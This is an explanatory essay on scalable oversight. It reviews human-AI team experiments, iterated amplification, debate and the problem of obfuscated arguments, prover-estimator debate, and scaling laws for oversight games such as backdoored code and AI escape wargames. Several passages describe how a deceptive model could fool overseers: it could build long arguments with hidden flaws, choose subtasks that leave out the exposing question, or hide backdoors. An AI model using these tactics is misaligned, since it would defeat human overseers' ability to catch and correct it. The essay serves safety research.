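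People were also more useful partners for a model than another model was. The correlation between which questions each partner got right was 0.60 for Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but about 0.41 for people and a model. Someone who always chose the right answer when either partner gave it would therefore gain more from pairing people with a model than from pairing the two models, even though people were less accurate than either model on the test questions. Adding a human judge may avoid some of the shared errors that limit voting among copies of one model.

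These figures probably overstate how much people would add to ordinary work, because Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a model scored below 70% in a trial run. They rejected several tests of AI monitoring because models already got about 96% right.

No real chooser came close to 78%. Shi and colleagues compared 260 combinations of dataset, model, type of assistance and measure of confidence. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 points below the better single source. However, some rules scored about a point higher than the model when all the test questions were pooled.

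The usual failure is that a model gives the same wrong answer every time, so its consistency makes it look reliable. The model's confidence was least helpful for catching the errors that matter most to an overseer. In 39 cases where people correctly refused an unsafe instruction, Sonnet answered all five times that the robot should go ahead, so a rule based on consistency chose Sonnet's answer.

### When the model splits the task

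Both research teams also tried a method based on decomposition. Shi and colleagues call it iterative subtask delegation. The procedure has five steps:

1. Gemini states the overall aim of the task and splits it into subtasks.
2. It answers each subtask several times. The share of answers that agree becomes its confidence.
3. It fills in the answers it is confident about and leaves the others blank.
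4. A person completes the blanks, and can change any answer that Gemini has filled in.
5. Gemini either splits the unresolved parts again or combines everything into a final answer, which the person reviews.

This reverses most of the original proposal, because the person now does A's part of the job. The aim is to use people's limited time where the model is least certain.

On the test questions, the votes of people who used the method were right 66.5% of the time, slightly more often than Gemini (64.9%) or people without help (64.6%). But the gains came on questions that Gemini got right, where oversight is least needed. Over the whole collection, the subtasks raised people's accuracy on those questions by 11.5 points and lowered it from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions Gemini got wrong.

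People without help corrected about 13 Gemini errors in every 100 questions, and people with Gemini's help corrected about eight. Someone who always picked the better of the rater's answer and Gemini's would score 76.6% with unassisted raters and about 71% with assisted ones. The assisted raters were more accurate, but their answers gave the researchers less information beyond Gemini's own answers.

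A likely reason is that people had little left to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. People were mostly reviewing its answers, which put them at risk of automation bias.

The choice of subquestions could also push people towards a conclusion. In one task, people had to decide which of two replies a user had preferred. The user was worried that writing for streaming services had changed the art. One reply addressed that concern, while the other began with general reassurance. All three people without help correctly chose the more specific reply. Gemini's subquestions included which reply gave a more "empathetic and detailed validation" of the concern, and which was better overall. It had filled in the same reply for both, so the steps looked like careful reasoning but only repeated its preference.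 All three people who saw its answers chose the wrong reply.

Splitting a question into subtasks could also lead people to a wrong answer when the model's own answer was right. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after an unnamed Danish singer and 60 years after an unnamed Danish producer. Gemini correctly answered Nicolas Winding Refn, but the method showed people the subtasks instead of that answer. The three people each started from a different producer that Gemini had suggested and ended with a different wrong director. One of them had seen Refn's name but reasoned their way to someone else.

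Xu and colleagues had found a more basic problem with an earlier version, in which GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks and passed a fifth of them to people. This seemed to help with looking up facts and answering questions about long texts, but accuracy on all three deception datasets was zero. The subtasks covered what a conversation was about, such as gardening advice, but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive, so even correct answers to all of them would not have helped people detect deception. The figures are rough because each deception dataset supplied only about ten questions, but the cause was clear from the subtasks.

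Splitting may not be the cause of the lost corrections. Shi and colleagues also tested a method without subtasks, in which people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason. Accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, a larger drop than with splitting. Xu and colleagues had similarly found that two suggested answers helped people significantly when the model was right, but not when it was wrong. They didn't find this imbalance with subtask delegation, though they had far fewer questions.

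Shi and colleagues didn't assign people to methods at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, accuracy on the model's errors fell by about 15 points with two methods and two models, which would be a large drop for such differences to explain.

They suggest showing people evidence instead of conclusions. In earlier fact-checking research they cite, people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its search results and supporting evidence but not its verdict. This resembles what worked on the story questions, where participants asked for a quotation and looked it up. A human who asks a model for facts and then draws the conclusion would be working the same way.

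### Who was stronger, and who split the question

The table classifies the experiments by the two features that matter most to the proposal. The last column compares the human and model together with whichever did better alone.

| Experiment | Stronger party | Who split the question | Pair against the better party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | Equal, or the model with better prompting | Some participants, by their own choice | 10 points higher |
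| Bowman and colleagues, stories | Model | Nobody, but participants asked for quotations | 10 points higher |
| Recchia and colleagues, conversation | Model | Participants could, but didn't have to | 6 points lower, or 2 with arguments for both answers |
| Recchia and colleagues, online research | Model | The model split the checking, for half of participants | 1 to 2 points lower |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, people better | Human | Almost nobody | Higher (g = +0.46) |
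| Vaccaro and colleagues, AI better | AI | Almost nobody | Lower (g = −0.54) |
| Xu and colleagues, choosing an answer | Model | Nobody | 0.4 points higher |
| Xu and colleagues, subtask delegation | Model | Model | 0.3 points higher |
| Shi and colleagues, choosing an answer | Nearly equal | Mostly nobody | 0.3 points lower on average |
| Shi and colleagues, subtask delegation | Nearly equal | Model | 1.6 points higher |

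None of these experiments reproduces the original setup, in which a person slightly better than the model chooses the subquestions and combines the answers. People who were stronger than the model hardly ever split the question, and when a method required splitting, a model at least as strong as the people chose the splits.

Three of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed come closer, because their designers decided in advance which parts of a task the AI would do and which people would do. On average the pair did better than either party alone, with a g of 0.22, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87. That range includes both a loss nearly as large as the one found when AI was stronger and a gain nearly twice as large as the one found when people were stronger.

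## Can the human rely on a model that is stronger, or that misleads?

The models in the team experiments made many mistakes, but nobody had set them up to deceive their partners. An overseer can't assume that a model is trying to help, so the proposal needs a reason to expect that A will stay trustworthy as it becomes more capable.

Christiano told Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, that he calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do. The safety argument starts with a well-meaning H and a model A that is aligned with H. If H chooses the subquestions and A answers them honestly, then the amplified system A⁺ should also be trying to do what H wants. A new model that learns to imitate A⁺ should inherit this aim, and H can then use it as the next assistant. If T(X) means that X is trying to do what H wants, each round relies on two steps:

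T(Aₙ) ⇒ T(Aₙ⁺) ⇒ T(Aₙ₊₁)

This approach is attractive because people don't have to make a very powerful system trustworthy all at once. Each new model is only a little more capable than the last one they trusted. But a failure in any round can spread to every later model. If each round had an independent 95% chance of preserving trustworthiness, the chance of preserving it through 11 rounds would be only about 57%.

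### Do trustworthy parts make a trustworthy whole?

Yudkowsky doubted the first step, from A to A⁺. He compared the workers in a large tree to the person in the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, who speaks only English but answers messages in Chinese by following written rules. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. If so, the person has no influence over what the room replies. For example, the person's taste in food can't affect the room's answer to a message asking what to order in a restaurant.

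The workers in Christiano's tree might be in the same position, since none of them understands the whole. Yudkowsky concluded that the system could do harm even if every worker means well.

Christiano replied that he wasn't claiming that every system made of aligned parts is aligned. In his view, misalignment comes from specific pressures within a system that push it towards the wrong results. He wanted to build weak agents free of such pressures, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding new pressures, and repeat the process. He agreed that well-meaning workers could still set up a harmful process by accident, such as a search that finds plans that manipulate the workers.

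This reply narrows the condition that the safety argument depends on, but someone still has to notice when a harmful search has begun. That may be difficult if the search is spread across thousands of workers. Ought had worried about failures of this kind, where no single step looks wrong.

*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that has to book a restaurant that suits everyone in a group. It has one tool to ask a guest for their favourite restaurants, one to find a restaurant that everyone likes, and one to book a table. If the agent books a table at every restaurant the guests mention before looking for one they all like, it could end up with 12 bookings for four guests with three favourites each. Someone who checked each tool separately would find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the order in which the agent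 used them.

Workers could use Ought's command for inspecting the whole tree to look for harmful searches. In one of Ought's examples, a worker asks whether any part of the computation searched through more than a million possibilities, and learns that the largest search covered 220. However, Ought points out a bootstrapping problem. If workers could reason reliably about such a large computation in small pieces, they could fix its failures, but they may not be able to reason that reliably until someone has fixed those failures.

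### Does a copy inherit good intentions?

The second step, from A⁺ to the next model, relies on imitation. Yudkowsky considered this the most interesting part of the proposal, because it might avoid a common problem with training on results. For example, you can easily test whether a program solves Rubik's cubes, but it is much harder to test whether it does nothing else. A program could pass every test while also making the computer's memory send out mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of a person would avoid this problem, because its answers would have only the properties that the person's answers have.

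We can conclude much less about safety if the imitation is inexact. Yudkowsky thought a copy of Christiano that was five IQ points less able but otherwise identical would be fairly safe. But a copy that merely seemed human to other people could still do anything that people can't detect. Imitating something exactly can also be harder than outperforming it. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but needs pen and paper to imitate one. Yudkowsky therefore suspected that a model able to imitate people well enough would already be powerful enough to deceive its trainers.

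Christiano agreed that the proposal couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He wanted A⁺ to inspect how A reached its answers, to catch harmful side effects that the answers alone would not reveal. This inspection requires A⁺ to be smarter than A. He also wanted separate methods for finding the situations in which A was most likely to behave badly. He called both hard problems, and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

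### A flaw that nobody can find

Even an overseer who knows that an argument is wrong may be unable to find the mistake. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They had found ways to prevent several kinds of cheating. One was to make a vague claim and later choose whichever meaning was most convenient. Their solution was to save a copy of the debater when the claim was made, so that the opponent could ask the copy what the claim meant.

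Barnes and Christiano had no solution for what they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which ones. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. They thought this might be an important limit on both debate and iterated amplification.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model claims that 8,633 is a prime number. If it weren't prime, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, which is about 92.9. The model therefore splits its claim into four:

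1. No number from 2 to 23 divides 8,633.
2. No number from 24 to 46 divides it.
3. No number from 47 to 69 divides it.
4. No number from 70 to 92 divides it.

The fourth claim is false, because 89 × 97 = 8,633. An honest model can detect that the conclusion is wrong without identifying the false claim. If 8,633 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁶³² by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 7,020, so 8,633 is not prime, but this calculation doesn't show which range contains a factor.

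With such a small number, anyone could try all 91 candidates. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. An honest model can prove that the number has factors, but it can't say which range contains one without solving a problem that nobody can solve. Checking a sample of the ranges doesn't help much. If there are a million ranges and only one contains a factor, checking 1,000 at random will find that range 0.1% of the time.

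Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest side could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors, so failing to name a factor is weak evidence that none exists. They were more concerned about ordinary questions, where the honest side may have no such explanation. They built obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

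The dishonest debater looks for a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right but has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater uses this subclaim to support the answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent subclaims of this kind are all true is only about one in a thousand. But an opponent who is unsure about each one can't confidently reject any of them.

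Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano began to write out two honest arguments about physics, and each already had around 30 steps when less than half complete. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of the individual steps to reach the right conclusion, which they thought was probably too much to ask. In both kinds of argument, nearly every step the judge checks is correct.

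The problem arises because the real reason for a belief may be very different from an argument that a layperson can follow. An engineer who has seen hundreds of transit projects might recognise that a passenger forecast is too high, yet find each of its 200 assumptions plausible when H asks about them. The same could happen to A if it had learned from records of those projects. It would be telling the truth both when it said that the forecast was wrong and when it said that it couldn't find the mistake.

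H could require A to write out the entire argument so that H can check every step. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a person can judge may be far too long to write, even if the model's own reasoning was short. Barnes and Christiano concluded that splitting works only for arguments small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless they contain many flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

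### A debater who is allowed to be unsure

An opponent doesn't have to find the flaw if the rules reward a well-judged doubt. This is the idea behind a protocol from Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, gives an answer and splits the argument for it. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely the claims are. The debate has five steps:

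1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge.

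In every round but the last, the estimator's error is the difference between its probability for a claim and the probability implied by its estimates for the parts. In the last round, the error is measured against the person's judgement instead. The prover gains points in proportion to the error if it correctly said whether the estimator's probability was too high or too low, and loses them if it was wrong.

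Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still reject the main claim, because it can also state that exactly one subclaim is false. The prover has to challenge one of these probabilities, but it will probably choose a true subclaim, for which the estimator's 90% was off by only 0.1. If the same happens in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw from both models.

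Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. First, an honest prover earns a guaranteed minimum on average, however the estimator behaves, if it can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable. Second, for any strategy that the prover uses, some estimator with a limited amount of extra computation can keep the prover's average reward down to

P(correct) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

Here P(correct) is how often the prover's answers are right, d is the number of levels, η is a small margin and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. An honest prover earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ points on average, which is 0.0625 when ρ = 2 and d = 3. With the same values, a prover that is right half the time can earn at most 0.031 + η. Training that rewards points should therefore favour correct answers.

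An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about the whole. If each subanswer has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. To overturn this claim, at least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the positive ones, would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. In a proof with ten steps, any one error breaks the argument, so ρ is 10.

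The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so an honest prover can lose. This is a safe way to fail, but it restricts the method mainly to questions that people settle by weighing many pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computers could check mathematical proofs separately.

The second result shows that a good estimator exists, but it doesn't show that training will find one. The proof builds the estimator by comparing its probabilities with the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. The limit on the estimator's computation also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims, because it contains a factor that is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so the prover could still win with a wrong answer to a particular question. It also assumes that the person is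 right about the final small claim.

The theory is still changing. An early version defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected the error, but they haven't tested the protocol with language models, so it is probably best to treat the protocol as a design for experiments.

### When the model is the stronger party

In prover-estimator debate, the person doesn't have to be as capable as the models, because another model challenges the prover and the person judges only the last claim. H does more in the original procedure: choosing the subquestions, deciding which subanswers to doubt and combining the results. H could reasonably do this when A was slightly weaker than H.

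On many tests, A is no longer weaker than the human. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, even the small model GPT-5-mini did much better than a single person. But test questions are narrower than most real work. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues wrote that the models on which researchers can reliably test alignment methods were still weaker than humans. They wrote that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. They warned that methods that work on such models may not work on more capable ones.

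When A is stronger, H can still make quick checks, such as looking up a quotation, but can no longer work out every doubtful subanswer alone. If A forecasts passenger numbers with a method that H doesn't understand, H has to accept the forecast, reject it or ask another copy of A. In his interview with Filan, Christiano compared people in this position to a rich person whose subordinates never quite carry out instructions, and who can't find out what is happening or whom to hold responsible.

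H may also be bad at choosing the subquestions, because someone who doesn't understand a subject well enough to answer a question about it may not know which smaller questions matter. Mai and colleagues therefore propose that a stronger model, the planner, divide the task into subtasks. A human-level AI solves each subtask and judges whether the solution fits human values. The planner then combines the solutions, and a separate program checks whether the result is correct. The planner learns from a reward that combines this check with the judgements of the individual solutions.

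People regularly retrain the human-level AI so that its judgements can change as human values do, which is one of the main reasons for the design. Mai and colleagues object that in recursive reward modelling, AI systems take over all the supervision once the models pass human ability, and people lose their influence.

Their scheme relies on what they call part-to-complete generalisation, the hypothesis that a planner which learns to produce acceptable pieces will also combine them acceptably. They haven't tested this, and their own restaurant example shows how it could fail. They suggest limiting how the planner can combine pieces. Banning nested loops, for instance, would have prevented the unnecessary bookings. They also advise against making the subtasks too simple, because this moves more of the difficult reasoning into the combination, which the human-level AI doesn't judge. They would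 have the human-level AI judge a summary of the whole solution, though the AI might not follow all the details.

The separate program is a more serious limitation. It may check whether code passes its tests, but no program can determine whether a transit policy is right, and factored cognition was meant for tasks of that kind. The reward also adds up the scores for all the pieces, so if those scores are positive, the planner could increase its reward by creating more pieces.

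In the experiments with subtask delegation, a model's choice of subtasks sometimes led people away from what mattered, even though it hadn't been trained to mislead them. A deceptive model that chose the subtasks would have more influence than one that only answered questions. It could leave out the one question that would expose a bad plan, even if every subanswer were true.

### How much weaker can the overseer be?

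Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tried to stop or catch an opponent. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the chance that the overseer wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

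A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in 11. Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings for a game, one as overseer and one as opponent, and compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model whose general rating was 400 points higher than the overseer's.

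| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player in a group who is secretly working against the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but at this gap the judge barely does better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The estimated success rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

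These estimates already allow for oversight in several stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Iterated amplification also proceeds in small steps. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. In one illustration, the final opponent has a 300-point advantage over the first overseer in the game, so by the formula a single stage succeeds 15% of the time. An overseer would have a 200-point advantage over an opponent with the same general rating. With two stages, each succeeds 43% of the time, so both succeed only 18% of the time. A third stage lowers the total to 16%. If opponents have the advantage even at equal general ability, adding stages doesn't seem to help.

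Some evidence from the individual games is encouraging. In the debate and wargame tests, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better opponents. In the code game, more capable models won more often as opponents, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. The backdoors that worked were no harder to detect. Oversight may therefore remain manageable for longer on tasks that favour the overseer.

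No people took part, so the results don't show how H would perform. The opponents were following instructions to deceive, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might behave differently. The games didn't test amplification either, since the overseers couldn't divide a hard question among many fast assistants. A⁺ might do better than these overseers, but it could close the gap only with subanswers it could trust.

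### Pieces that stay hard

Bowkis and colleagues argue that splitting a question may fail even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. In their main example, AI agents research whether the next, more capable agent is secretly pursuing its own goals. An overseer can divide this into smaller questions, but some will still require difficult judgements, such as how relevant an experiment is if it used a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Experts may disagree, and a wrong answer could undermine any safety assessment that relies on the experiment.

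Existing protocols assume that one person can judge each piece of a question clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting a question can still be useful if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but it is not yet known whether the pieces are easier to judge in alignment research.

Experts who agree may share the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues mention that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, an invisible substance that was supposed to carry light waves. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. If copies of one of those physicists had split up a question about light, most would probably have relied on the aether in their subanswers. Physicists could correct the mistake because they could keep testing their ideas safely, but an overseer who wrongly decides that a dangerous AI is safe may not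 get a second chance.

Correct pieces can also give a misleading result when combined. Suppose agents write ten papers that each offer some evidence that the next model is safe, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. An overseer who treats the papers as independent will think the case for safety is much stronger than it is. Errors may also be correlated because the agents share training data, the human reviewers share biases, or the papers share methods. These connections can be hard to find, because a group of papers can be related even if no two of them appear to be. They can also change suddenly. If a new model learns a kind of deception that researchers had thought impossible, every paper that assumed it was impossible fails at the same time.

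Prover-estimator debate allows for part of this, since the estimator can say that several subclaims are likely to fail together. But even ten subclaims have 1,024 possible combinations of true and false, and a safety assessment might draw on hundreds of papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could write a few new papers that capture what the whole collection shows, so that people have less to check. The agents would earn a higher score if another agent could use the new papers to predict the conclusions of the originals. However, a short version that reproduces those conclusions could also reproduce an error they all share. The overseer could instead ask an agent to choose the most important existing papers, but would then have to trust that choice.
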